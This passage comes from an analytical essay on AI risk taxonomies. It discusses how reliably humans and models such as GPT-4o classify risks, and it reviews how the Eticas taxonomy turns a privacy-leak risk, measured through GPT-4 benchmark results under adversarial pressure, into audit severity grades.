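A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 50 risks had the same mix as the full set, 0.76 is a good result, but the agreement is weaker than the 84% figure makes it seem.

GPT-4o's disagreements with the repository are more informative than the score. One entry describes an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. GPT-4o put it under malicious use, while the repository has it under AI system safety. Rao and colleagues accept that both can be right, because many risks fit several categories. If so, a rule for choosing the main category might resolve such disagreements, but more careful coders would not.

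Rao and colleagues also reviewed every classification in their final catalog and found fewer than 1% to be wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people checking a suggested label probably disagree with it less often than people choosing a label from scratch would.

The governance map has even less published evidence of agreement. An earlier announcement, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents, but the announcement doesn't report agreement rates for the models or the reviewers.

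The clearest evidence on whether two people would classify the same case alike comes from the study of flaws in language-model software, in which two coders agreed much more often after discussing their rules. Both coders were researchers on the project, and they were labelling technical faults, which leave less to interpretation than an incident involving a forgotten key, an attacker and unknown victims.

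A better test would have people who did not design the scheme classify the same incident reports, and would publish their agreement separately for each field. For LiteLLM, they would probably agree on the entity and disagree on the timing, which a single overall score would not show.

### Can an auditor use a taxonomy?

Even perfect agreement on a risk's label would not show how serious the risk is in a particular system. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the AI auditing company Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that most work on taxonomies is theoretical and offers no route to a real audit. They write that a taxonomy "functions as a glossary" unless auditors can turn a named risk into a test, the test into a measurement, and the measurement into a judgement that a regulator will accept.

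Leaks of personal information illustrate the steps. A single risk can have several mechanisms, since a model may reveal something that a user gave it or something it memorised in training. Each mechanism gets its own tests and its own severity scale from 0 to 5.

For the first mechanism, they used published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials without adversarial pressure, 51% under moderate pressure and 84% under stronger pressure. They converted these rates to severity scores of 1, 4 and 5. The worst result determines the grade, so the model received an E, the lowest.

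Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide the sharp change between the first and second tests. The severity scales also rate a memorised leak as more harmful than a leak of information a user had supplied, because the user at least knew that the model had received it. A memorised leak therefore reaches the top severity at 30%, compared with 60% for user-supplied information.

The example shows that an auditor can apply a taxonomy, but it isn't a full audit. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that they used benchmark results rather than testing a client's system, and that the severity scales are a first attempt. The taxonomy has 70 subcategories in use, but Eticas keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private, so outsiders can check the reasoning for this example but not for most other grades. Eticas also stands to gain commercially if people believe other taxonomies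 are not ready for audits.

Their method does make untested mechanisms easy to see. The taxonomy lists a third mechanism, in which one customer's information reaches another, but Eticas has no test for it yet, so an auditor would find an empty entry there. An ordinary list of risks would not show which mechanisms had been tested.

A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times and count the leaks, but this method cannot measure supply-chain risks such as LiteLLM's forgotten key. For those, an auditor could check whether the company cancels exposed keys, how long this takes and who can publish a release. NIST's Profile already links its risks to suggested actions of this kind, so not all taxonomies are only glossaries, although the Profile has no severity scale.

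#### The value of shared words

A common vocabulary is useful even before anyone has validated it, mainly because people who use a word such as "privacy" may otherwise think they agree when they are discussing different problems, as Slattery and colleagues point out. Shared categories also let researchers combine evidence. Rao and colleagues could not have compared model cards, research papers and news reports without them, and the comparison raised questions that others can now investigate.

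Eticas relies on this too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their entry for personal information to seven other frameworks, including NIST's and MIT's, so that one test can provide evidence for several sets of requirements. This would be much harder if every framework described the risk only in long paragraphs.

The defence works well for finding and comparing records, but not for measuring trends. A company that finds the LiteLLM compromise under "security" in one database and "misuse" in another can search both headings. But comparing yearly totals would not show whether supply-chain attacks are increasing, because the totals could also change if different people classified the incidents.
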